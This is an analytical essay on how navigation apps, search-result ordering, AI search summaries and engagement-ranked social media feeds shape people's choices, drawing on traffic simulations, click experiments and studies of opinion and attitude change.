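Advice that helps one driver can have a different effect when thousands follow it. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used GPS records of private cars to estimate where people were travelling, and got routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They then raised the share of cars following one service's routes from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each step ten times, changing which cars followed the service.

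The remaining cars imitated drivers without an app. For each car, the software multiplied the expected travel time on every road by a random number between one and five, then picked the route that looked fastest. This gave the cars reasonable but varied routes.

The simulations measured route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car uses. It rose by about 1% or less at first, then began to fall once somewhere between 25% and 50% of cars were following a service. The table shows the results for heavy traffic.

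| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in route diversity at full adoption | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of CO₂ emissions on the largest roads, from no adoption to full adoption | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |
| Adoption with the lowest emissions per car | 70–80% | 60–100%, depending on the service | 20–70%, depending on the service |

The services generally reduced emissions when few people used them. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom kept reducing them up to full adoption, by 19 to 22%. In Rome, emissions rose above the level without any app as more drivers used the apps, by 9.1% with Bing Maps and 2.2% with Google Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest this is because the apps sent Rome's drivers onto a few major roads that were already busy, whereas in Milan they sent drivers onto roads that had been fairly empty.

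Competition between the apps doesn't solve the problem. Routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average, and the results were similar when drivers used a mix of services. A driver who switches to a rival because of the traffic will probably get a similar route.

The size of the effect depends partly on the comparison. Random errors spread the cars without an app over many roads, but real drivers share habits and may crowd onto the same main roads even without advice. Cornacchia and colleagues found consistent results with smaller and larger errors, but each car's errors were still independent of the others'. They also asked the services for routes on future dates to reflect typical traffic, whereas a live app would send some drivers elsewhere once a road filled up. They think they probably underestimated the real effect, because apps and drivers keep adapting to each other, but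 live rerouting could also make it smaller.

Full adoption in the simulation also means that every driver follows every suggestion. If 80% of drivers used an app and followed it on 57% of trips, as in Samson and Sumi's small sample, about 46% of trips would follow its advice (0.8 × 0.57). That is around the point where route diversity starts to fall and well below the level that produced the largest losses.

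### How correct advice can slow everyone down

A driver who joins a busy road slows the cars behind her, but her app counts only her own travel time. Suppose 1,000 people drive into a city each morning. The back roads always take 25 minutes. The main road takes

10 + n/50

minutes, where n is the number of cars on it. At first only 200 people know that the main road is quicker. Then an app starts telling everyone else.

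| Cars on the main road | Time on the main road (minutes) | Average time for all 1,000 drivers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 22.8 |
| 375 | 17.5 | 22.2 |
| 550 | 21 | 22.8 |
| 750 | 25 | 25 |

The early users save a lot of time and delay others only a little. When 375 cars are already on the main road, one more driver saves 7.5 minutes but adds 1/50 of a minute to each of the other 375 trips, which is also 7.5 minutes in total. Everyone who joins after that adds more time to the others' trips than she saves. But the app's advice that the main road is quicker for her remains accurate until 750 cars are using it.

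By then, the 800 people who used to take the back roads still need 25 minutes, while the 200 who always knew about the main road each need 11 minutes more than before. Nobody received bad advice, and nobody can now save time by changing route.

Concentrating traffic on fewer streets doesn't always do this damage on its own. In another test, Cornacchia and colleagues simulated a simple grid of streets where all the cars had the same starting point and destination. As more drivers used navigation apps, the cars kept to fewer streets, but emissions kept falling. When the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, emissions stopped falling because the quickest routes met in the middle of the grid.

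Fuel-saving routes have the same problem. TomTom's eco-routing produced much the same pattern as the other services, because a route that uses little fuel when it is quiet may use more when everyone takes it. Many people seem willing to choose such routes. Samson and Sumi cite a web survey in which 49% of people picked the fuel-efficient route home from a sample navigation screen and 18% picked the fastest.

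Google says that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025. That number doesn't show how many would have driven the same way without the suggestion. If an app selects the fuel-saving route by default, some users may not have made any choice about fuel. Google also compares a saving to taking more than 630,000 petrol cars off the road for a year in *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably*. An independent trial that randomly changed the default could show how much of such a saving comes from the app.

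### Towns with unwanted through traffic

According to Pedreschi and colleagues, in 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small New Jersey town with narrow, hilly streets. The traffic got so bad that people couldn't get out of their driveways.

This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the Italian simulations, where the apps moved traffic onto the largest roads. The results probably differ because the simulations used typical traffic, while the drivers near Leonia were avoiding a jam. Shortcuts through small towns depend on live conditions, so the simulations are poor evidence about them.

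Leonia is also hard to reconcile with the view that suggestions are harmless because people can refuse them. The drivers could refuse, but the residents had no suggestion to refuse, and deleting the app from their own phones would not have removed the cars from their street. They were in a similar position to the clinic that cannot refuse its place in a search ranking.

A town has some influence over the routes because navigation software accounts for traffic rules. Italian cities restrict access to certain zones, and the services in the simulations already respected those limits. UC ITS's *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a policy brief from a University of California transport institute, proposes a road charge as a possible remedy for congestion on local streets. According to the brief, a few companies now provide driving directions to most of the US population, and tens of thousands of ride-hailing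 drivers in a single city can be using the same app.

A charge works by changing which route is best for the driver. In the example with 1,000 drivers, a charge on the main road that drivers disliked as much as 7.5 extra minutes would limit traffic there to 375 cars, the number that gives the lowest average travel time. The app would still recommend the best route for each driver, as long as it counted the charge.

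As far as anyone has shown, no company was trying to fill Leonia with cars. The jam was therefore an effect of the apps' influence rather than control, though it counts as power in Dahl's sense. An operator that keeps sending cars through the town after residents complain is knowingly accepting the jam, but it controls the traffic only if it aims at a particular level and adjusts the routes to reach it.

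### A trial that spread traffic on purpose

Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services optimise each driver's route separately. Their reason is that a service can't force drivers to follow its recommendations or predict whether they will, so it can't achieve the best result for the whole road network.

Google has since tested how much it can achieve when not all drivers follow its recommendations. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe a six-month experiment that their company ran in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers selected roughly 100 often-congested road segments. On some days the software added a penalty to these segments, which made it more likely to recommend other routes with similar travel times. On other days it worked as usual, for comparison.

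The modified software changed the recommendation on fewer than 2% of the trips Google observed. Speeds on the selected segments rose by about 2%, which would cut about 12 seconds from a ten-minute stretch. Fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received extra cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. People who weren't using the app benefited too.

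These gains are small, and the figures are Google's own, but they show that an operator can improve traffic without knowing what any particular driver will do. It needs only enough drivers to follow, and it can learn how many usually do from the trips it records. Google got some improvement by redirecting very few trips, though the best possible traffic may remain out of reach, as Cornacchia and colleagues assume.

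Çolak, Lima and González calculated in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* that drivers could collectively save a lot of time if a central system gave moderate weight to the common good. Some drivers would have to accept routes that took a few minutes longer, according to *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (Physics Today, 2016), which summarises a study of five cities. *Recalculating! By not driving the optimal route, you're causing traffic jams* (The Conversation) suggests compensating these drivers with points or vouchers, so that they would know about the detour and could decide whether it was worth it.

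The Google trial, by contrast, added a penalty to about a thousand stretches of road, like the hidden bridge penalty in the dentist example. A driver whose route changed was following a suggestion Google had chosen partly to benefit other traffic. This was mild steering, since the alternative took a similar time. If the penalty also applied after a driver ignored the first suggestion, the app would have kept directing her away from the selected roads, which would be control in the full sense. Arora and Kreidieh don't say whether Google told drivers about the experiment.

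Drivers' habits give an operator considerable room to steer them. A driver who would change route only to save three to five minutes may not look for an alternative if the app's suggestion adds only one or two. An operator can therefore go slightly beyond the obedience constraint on each trip, recommending a route a little slower than the driver's best option, either to reduce traffic on a bridge or to send people past an advertiser.

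Google could also use this kind of trial to measure its influence directly. It would need to compare how many drivers used the selected segments on modified and ordinary days, counting only trips where the modified software recommended a different route. The difference would be Dahl's M for the recommendation. Arora and Kreidieh report speeds and fuel use but not this difference. It would be more informative than a survey because it excludes drivers who would have taken that route anyway.

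### Whether reliance makes refusal harder

One woman in Samson and Sumi's study sometimes ignores her app on purpose. She doesn't want to depend on it, because she feels "incapacitated" when she can't use it. Hebblewhite and Gillett think this kind of dependence undermines Sunstein's claim that drivers can easily refuse GPS directions.

Hebblewhite and Gillett distinguish route knowledge, which is remembering a series of turns, from survey knowledge, which is a mental map that lets a person work out another way when a road is closed. Someone following spoken directions needs neither, and practises at most route knowledge. Over time, they argue, she pays less attention to her surroundings and remembers less of them, until she can no longer judge the directions or manage without them.

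Hebblewhite and Gillett support this with field experiments in which people found their way on foot or by car. Those who used GPS drew worse sketches of the area afterwards than people who had used other aids, and did worse when they had to find their way again without help. In a survey of Londoners, the people who used GPS most had the poorest overall knowledge of their surroundings, even if they had lived there a long time. Hebblewhite and Gillett also mention drivers who followed bad directions into lakes or hundreds of kilometres the wrong way, but acknowledge that these cases are extreme.

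Most of this evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Hebblewhite and Gillett make. A visitor who follows directions through a new town and remembers little of it hasn't learned the town, but she may still read a map as well as before. The London survey can't show whether GPS use or poor navigation came first, since people who are bad at finding their way have more reason to use GPS. Hebblewhite and Gillett also note the reply that drivers learn new skills by using the devices, such as interpreting unclear instructions.

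The recorded trips also suggest that drivers can generally refuse an app's advice. All 17 drivers were experienced users of navigation software, yet they chose their own regular route on 16 of 31 commutes. They relied on the app mostly in places they didn't know, where a driver without one would have needed a map or directions from someone. More worryingly, people who have used an app since they learned to drive, and have never built up a regular route without it, may find it harder to refuse. We can't learn much about them from a study of 17 people who had all been driving for at least a year.

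Any loss may also depend on how the app gives directions. In experiments by Klaus Gramann and colleagues that Hebblewhite and Gillett describe, people navigated a virtual city using instructions that included landmarks, such as turning left at an Italian restaurant with a red sign. They paid more attention to their surroundings and later found their way better without help. These directions were just as easy to follow, so an app could guide people to their destination and still leave them better able to navigate without it.

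Researchers could separate the two claims by recruiting habitual users and asking a random half to drive familiar trips without directions for a year. Before and after that year, everyone would find their way around an unfamiliar town with only a paper map. If those who kept using the app got worse at this, or the others got better, reliance would be affecting a general skill and not just drivers' knowledge of their own streets. The researchers could also have the app suggest a route that was clearly five minutes too long, if the drivers had agreed beforehand to such tests. If those who had kept using directions were less likely to reject the route, reliance would be making refusal harder.

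## Search engines: how far the order of results decides the choice

A woman in a waiting room searches for her drug's side effects and opens the second result. How much the order of results decided her choice depends on which page she would have opened if the same pages had appeared in a different order. Nobody can know that for a single search, but researchers can measure the average effect of order over thousands of searches.

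### A measure of what a platform could do

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to express this as a number. Performative power is the largest average change in users' behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm within a stated set of alternatives. For a search engine, the formula is

PP = sup over a in A of (1/|Q|) × Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

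Q is a set of searches, and |Q| is how many there are. The investigator chooses an outcome z, such as 1 if the user clicks on a certain page and 0 if not. For a search q, z₀(q) is the outcome under the current ranking and zₐ(q) is the outcome under an alternative arrangement a. E is the expected value, used because the same person might click differently on another occasion. Σ adds up the changes over all searches, and dividing by |Q| gives the average. A is the set of alternatives, and sup (supremum) gives the largest average that any of them would produce.

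Dahl's M also compares two situations, but it lets opposite changes cancel out. For example, if moving a page down loses it a click in 25 searches out of 100 and gains it a click in 6 others, perhaps because some people distrust whatever comes first, M is 0.19. The average in the formula is 0.31, because it counts all 31 searches that ended differently. An experiment can observe only the net change, since the same person can't make the same search for the first time under both orders. The experiment therefore gives a lower bound on performative power.

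Hardt and his co-authors prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little more by steering its users than by predicting them better. In their model of a market, a monopoly can have a lot of this power, while two firms with perfectly interchangeable services may have none.

### Moving the first result

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how the order of search results affects clicks, using a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google, the extension briefly hid the page, chose at random among the normal page and six altered versions, and showed the version it had chosen. This took about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from a first round of testing gave no sign that people noticed. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85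 participants produced 56,971 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when it was swapped with the second result. The paper reports this relative drop as 42% in one passage and 44% in another.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42–44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
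| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, ads and shopping box added | 66% |

The last four rows apply only to the 3.2% of searches where Google normally shows a shopping box. The extension couldn't add anything to a page, so the researchers estimated the effect of ads and boxes by hiding them.

The page shown first received the most clicks on average. But people also responded to the pages themselves, since Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than its second or third choice did when placed there. The order mattered more for searches with more candidate pages. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results in such searches are closer in relevance.

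If they are right, the order influences searchers most when they have little to lose by following it. The woman gives up nothing by opening the first of two equally good pages about her drug, but the clinic that wrote the other page could lose almost half its visitors from that search because of the swap. The comparison also assumes that the pages are equally good. A search can have millions of candidate pages but only a few accurate ones, and a patient may not be able to tell which they are.

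The participants were the researchers' acquaintances and other contacts, so they don't represent searchers in general. The extension collected data only when somebody clicked, so it missed searches that ended on the results page. The study measured clicks rather than beliefs, and it ran before AI summaries became common in search results.

Performative power is a capacity that a search engine might never use. Measuring it therefore supports the view that arranging choices is power, and quantifies Yeung's claim about search rankings, but doesn't show that Google steers anyone. A defender of free refusal can accept every number in the table and still ask how Google has used this power.

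### The Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service in its search results. The Commission found that Google had moved rival services down the general results, often by several places, while giving its own service prominent boxes that rivals could not use. Google appealed, arguing in part that the Commission's analysis of clicks contained errors. The EU's General Court dismissed the appeal, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

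Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their altered pages as mild versions of this conduct. They then calculate how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. Suppose 80% of a rival's visitors arrive from Google, and 70% of those click when the site is among the top two results. The first result can lose 66% of its clicks, and they assume that the average over both places is a fifth lower, or about 53%. Google could then redirect

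0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30%

of all visits to the site. The first number is realistic, since the Commission found that up to 82% of visits to such services came through Google, but the second is an assumption. The 66% also includes the effect of ordinary ads, which weren't part of the alleged conduct. Using the figure for the shopping box alone (53%, or 42% after the same reduction) gives about 24%, which is still enough to matter to almost any business.

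If the Commission is right, Google steered shoppers, because it moved them towards a goal of its own, even though each shopper could have scrolled down to a rival. That doesn't necessarily mean shoppers paid more or bought the wrong things, and neither the Powermeter data nor this calculation can show whether they did.

### Whether the order changes opinions

People can click on a search result without believing what the page says. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson tested whether rankings also affect votes. In 2015 they published five experiments with more than 4,500 participants in the United States and India. In the basic design, undecided people read short descriptions of two candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine and answered the same questions again. Everyone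 had access to the same 30 real web pages about a past election. The researchers changed only the order, randomly assigning each person a ranking that favoured one candidate, the other or neither.

In the American experiments, support for the candidate at the top of the ranking rose by 37% to 63%. These are relative increases, so if a group was evenly split before searching, 69% to 82% of it would support that candidate afterward. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect. They also tested about 2,000 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, when people knew the candidates and were hearing from the campaigns every day. Epstein estimated that the rankings could increase support there by more than 20%.

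Few people noticed the bias, only 8.6% in the largest American experiment. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication by Epstein's side, reports that those people shifted even further than the rest, and suggests that people may put too much faith in computer output. But participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who did may have read more of the pages, and so more of the one-sided material. Epstein reported that in a later British experiment with almost 4,000 people, alerts identifying the bias reduced its effect somewhat, which suggests that a clear warning helps more than a vague suspicion.

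The experiments favoured a large effect. The participants were undecided, the search engine was almost their only source, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards. A voter who also talks to her family and watches the news for six months might change her opinion much less. But real searchers see rankings repeatedly, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to content with a similar bias produces larger and larger shifts.

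Epstein also claims that Google has used its rankings to help candidates it favours, including Hillary Clinton in 2016. Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, denied in *Politico* in 2015 that the company had ever reordered results to manipulate users' views. The experiments can't settle this because the researchers biased the rankings themselves. Someone would have to compare Google's actual election rankings with a defensible standard of relevance, which is difficult when one candidate gets more favourable coverage.

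According to the replication, researchers have partly or fully reproduced the effect several times since 2015. The researchers who ran the replication have a stake in the result, and Epstein was in a dispute with Google over his own website before he began this research. This background is a reason to want more replications by outsiders, but it can't explain why randomly assigned groups ended up with different opinions.

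Being swayed by the order of results can be rational. Someone whose search engine has usually put the best pages first has good reason to give the top results more weight, just as a driver who trusts her navigation app has reason to take the highway it recommends.

### People paid to try another search engine

Google has long argued that competition is one click away. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this ease of switching protects people. They recruited American desktop users in the spring of 2024 and tracked their searches with a browser extension for two months. The final sample contained 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google.

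When researchers asked Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it, only 1.2% chose Bing, though most had little experience of it. The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. After the two weeks, everyone in this group had to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. In a follow-up survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

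A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, and nobody asked them to choose again. Of those who complied, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Of the people who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. The same inertia presumably keeps some people on Google. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine, although switching takes almost no effort.

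This weakens the claim that users will leave a service that treats them badly, which is one step in the case for free refusal. Leaving was easy, but people didn't know what they would find elsewhere, and many weren't thinking about it. Still, most Google users prefer Google, some of them strongly. The researchers calculate that making Bing the default on every browser would cost consumers an average of $73 a year each, because many would stay with a service they like less.

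The experiment also tested the effect of worse results. For half of the people who accepted $10 to try Bing, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on every page without telling them. These people clicked on the top result much less often and rated Bing lower than the other half did. Even so, their opinion of Bing compared with Google was slightly better than before they tried it. Once they could choose freely again, Bing's share of their searches was 3.4 percentage points lower than in the other half, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true loss could be zero or as high as about nine points.

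So people noticed worse rankings but may not have left because of them. A company would risk little by making a much smaller change, such as moving a rival down one place. The result is not conclusive, because the participants were Google users trying a service they expected to be poor, and two weeks is a short time to become annoyed enough to leave. They were also younger and better educated than Americans overall, and the study didn't cover phones.

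### One answer in place of a list

Search engines increasingly put an answer written by a language model above the list of results. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a two-week experiment with 1,065 American desktop users in January and February 2026. Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, appeared for about 42% of searches. For a random group, a browser extension removed the summaries and moved the remaining results up.

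On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people whose summaries had disappeared. Agarwal and Sen's later account on ProMarket puts the drop at 39.8%. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches didn't change. The drop came mostly from searches where the summary was at the top of the page, and the first three results lost the most clicks.

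Observational data point the same way. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They rarely clicked on the sources cited in the summary. The searches may also differ in other ways (simple questions may be more likely to trigger a summary), so the randomised experiment is better evidence of cause.

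People can click less without being worse off. Someone who wants to know when a pharmacy closes doesn't need to open its website if the results page shows the answer. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) calls this "good abandonment" and describes a ranking change that increased clicks but reduced estimated good abandonment. But while publishers lost visitors to the summaries, Agarwal and Sen found that people were just as satisfied with their searches, and said they found information just as easily, when the summaries were removed.

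A summary can also broaden what people read. Before launching the feature publicly, *The Washington Post* tested AI answers above the search results on its own site, citing up to five of its articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses data from 37,561 readers in this experiment and concludes that the answers spread readers' collective attention more widely. The newspaper owned all the articles, whereas Google's summaries keep readers away from other publishers' sites.

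Two studies also tested the effect on beliefs. Before the current AI summaries existed, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested whether a single answer, in a box above the results or from a voice assistant, could shift the opinions and votes of 1,736 Americans. They described the effect as a powerful form of influence. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, while others had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms.

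Either kind of summary moved people's attitudes towards the view it presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a person in the middle of the group without a summary to roughly the 60th percentile. Summaries about harms also changed people's stated intentions and which policies they supported. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either when the researchers tested them separately. Harm summaries changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, but placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy support.

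These shifts are modest, and the researchers measured them right after people read the page. The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment measures what a search company could do with them, not what Google's summaries do now. People who trusted AI more tended to shift further, and those who knew less about an issue were more open to summaries about its benefits.

A summary is harder to refuse than a list because the reader can't see what it leaves out. When the woman sees a list of results about her drug, she can tell the clinic's page, the manufacturer's page and the patients' forum apart, and she can skip the first. A summary may combine all three and omit a side effect that only the forum mentions. She can still scroll down, but she sees no reason to. Counting clicks would miss this effect, because she may not click on anything. The formula for performative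 power still applies if z records what she believes or does afterwards, such as whether she takes the drug with food.

### Separating the page from its place

The reversed Bing pages give a rough estimate of how much the order of results affects which ones people click. In the normal order, people clicked on results with an average rank of 1.64. When the order was reversed, the results they clicked on had an average original rank of 5.06. That average would have stayed at 1.64 if people had chosen the same pages regardless of position, and risen to 11 − 1.64 = 9.36 on a page of ten results if they had clicked on the same positions regardless of content. The actual rise of 3.42 is 44% of the rise that position alone would have produced, or 60% if the page had eight results.

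So position accounted for about half of the choice among results, at least for these users. The estimate covers only searches that led to a click on an ordinary result, and it mixes very different searches. Someone looking for her bank's website will probably find it even if it is at the bottom of the page, while someone comparing headache remedies may open whatever comes first. The estimate also comes from an extreme change in the order. People probably search harder when the top results are obviously poor than when two good pages swap positions, so position could matter more in an ordinary reordering.

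A better experiment would randomly reorder results for consenting users and separate searches for a known site from searches for advice. Experts who didn't know the original order would rate the pages, so researchers could tell whether reordering led people to worse information or only to a different page of the same quality. For questions with a correct answer, such as which drugs are dangerous together, they could test what people believed a month later. They could also remove one important fact from a random half of AI summaries and check who found it elsewhere. If most people did, the summary would have influenced where they looked without determining what they concluded.

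## Feeds: whether engagement shows what people want or overrides it

The woman in the waiting room hadn't planned to spend ten minutes on her feed. The company's software records those ten minutes and treats them as evidence that she liked what she saw. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, because it is based on the assumption that people's choices reveal what they want. It works fairly well when someone compares two routes at her kitchen table, but less well when the next video starts by itself.

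### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of people who do things they don't want to do. In its example, a party guest eats nearly all the potato chips in front of her, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. She may love chips, or she may be hoping he will move the bowl out of reach.

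The model divides a user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2". Each item in a feed appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. She sees 1/(1 − q) items on average before her reflective self has had enough, and then another p/(1 − p) because her impulsive self keeps going. This gives

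expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose the woman wants ten videos on average (q = 0.9), each video is worth 1.5 to her, and the time it takes to watch is worth 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos she watches on average | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
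| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

If a company tried increasingly moreish videos on a user, her sessions would grow by half, and then she would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only moreishness changes. In that case, the longest sessions give her exactly zero benefit.

The company can't tell from the length of her sessions which situation it is in. If the videos held her interest for longer without being moreish at all, she might also watch 15 (q = 14/15 and p = 0), but her benefit would be 7.5.

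As with the biased navigation app, a user is protected only if she knows what to expect. If the woman thinks p is 3/4 when it is 9/10, she opens the app expecting a benefit of 2, but on average she watches 19 videos and loses 4.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Suppose the more gripping videos are also better, so that v is 1.5 + p. As p rises from 0 to about 0.68, her sessions grow from 10 videos to 12 and her benefit nearly doubles, from 5 to 9.7. After that, her sessions keep growing but her benefit falls, reaching zero at about 24 videos. The company's early tests would correctly suggest that longer sessions meant happier users, but it would harm her by continuing to rely on those tests once her benefit started to fall.

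Design features such as autoplay and enforced breaks change how often the impulsive self decides. With p at 5/6, the woman watches an average of five videos after she has had enough. If the app always paused by the third of these and let her reflective self decide, she would watch only about 2.1. Her benefit would rise from 0 to 2.9, but her sessions would shrink from 15 videos to 12, and the company might conclude that the pause had made the app worse.

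Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on a greedy company. They point out that a well-meaning browser plug-in would make the same mistake if it had only clicks to learn from. Users' tastes also stay the same in their model, unlike in the calm and outrage example. But the model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones, which a critic could reject. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and says afterwards that she should have read a book may be describing an ideal she has no wish to live by.

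### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether real people are divided in this way. They separated habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more later, from self-control problems, where a person uses an app more than they would have chosen in advance. A keen runner, for example, may have a strong habit and not regret it.

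The 2020 experiment covered six popular apps and about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group to use the apps less for about three weeks. If the apps weren't habit-forming, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped. The payments cut use by 39% while they lasted, and the group was still using the apps less several weeks afterwards.

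To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random group a tool to limit their own future use of the apps. A person who always sticks to her plans would gain nothing from such a limit. People with the tool used the apps about 16% less, though nobody paid them to.

Allcott and his co-authors then used an economic model to estimate how much people would use the apps without self-control problems. They attributed 31% of use to these problems. For someone who spends two hours a day on the apps, that is about 37 minutes she would rather not spend. On this estimate, engagement mostly shows what people want, but a company that counts every minute as a success is wrong about nearly a third of them.

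The experiment also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. This weakens the protection in Kleinberg's model, where the user knows how a visit will probably go before she opens the app. Optional time limits may also not be enough, since people who underestimate the problem will set limits that are too loose or none at all.

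The 31% doesn't measure the effect of ranking, because a time-ordered feed or a lively group chat can also take up more time than a person planned. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different feeds and offer time limits to half of each group.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit and self-control problems, which can be quite mild. A clinical diagnosis applies to a person rather than to a share of her screen time, and it requires lasting loss of control and serious harm. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but no social media disorder. Kleinberg and his co-authors also distinguish moreishness from addiction. Their model, unlike models of addictive substances, does not include the way past use changes the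 body and so changes how a person feels with or without the next dose.

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood object to the casual use of the word "addiction". In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), 18% of a sample of American Instagram users thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood argue that the label can itself make people feel less able to control their use. Their 2% is compatible with the 31% in *Digital Addiction*, because many people can each lose half an hour a day without being ill.

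Social media companies also deny that they designed their products to addict young people. Regulators often speak of "addictive design", but Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that the term has no precise definition. Isola uses it for a service that combines design features, personal data and algorithms to keep people engaged for as long as possible. Infinite scroll removes stopping points, notifications bring people back, and the software selects what each person is likely to find rewarding. Isola compares the feed to a slot machine because users can't tell when the next good post will come.

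### Asking people about the posts they see

Researchers can also check revealed preference by asking people whether they want what the software picked for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

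The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness and anxiety, by about half as much. The political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. They also felt happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious, although the researchers had predicted that a feed built to retain users would make them less angry and sad.

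These differences alone don't show that the ranking overrode anyone's wishes, because a person might want angry posts. But participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks their feed. For politics, at least, the ranking seems to have increased engagement without giving people more of what they said they wanted.

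Milli and her co-authors then built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have shown people more opinions they already held. What people say they want isn't a perfect guide either, since it is easy to disapprove of angry posts when a researcher asks. The participants also rated only about 20 tweets at a time and reported their feelings straight away, so the study can't show whether the feeds had a lasting effect on their political attitudes.

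The comparison with accounts people chose to follow matters because users often find extreme material on their own. Milli and colleagues cite research showing that people frequently reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. A record of what someone watched can't show how much of it the platform's recommendations caused.

### Changing the feed and measuring attitudes

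During the 2020 US election, academic researchers working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a time-ordered feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). People with the time-ordered feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured.

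So the ranking had a large effect on how long people stayed, but no detectable effect on what they believed. This counts against the idea that ranked feeds quickly remake people's politics. But the participants had already used ranked feeds, often for years. The trial tested whether any effects would disappear within three months of switching the ranking off, not whether the ranking had ever had an effect.

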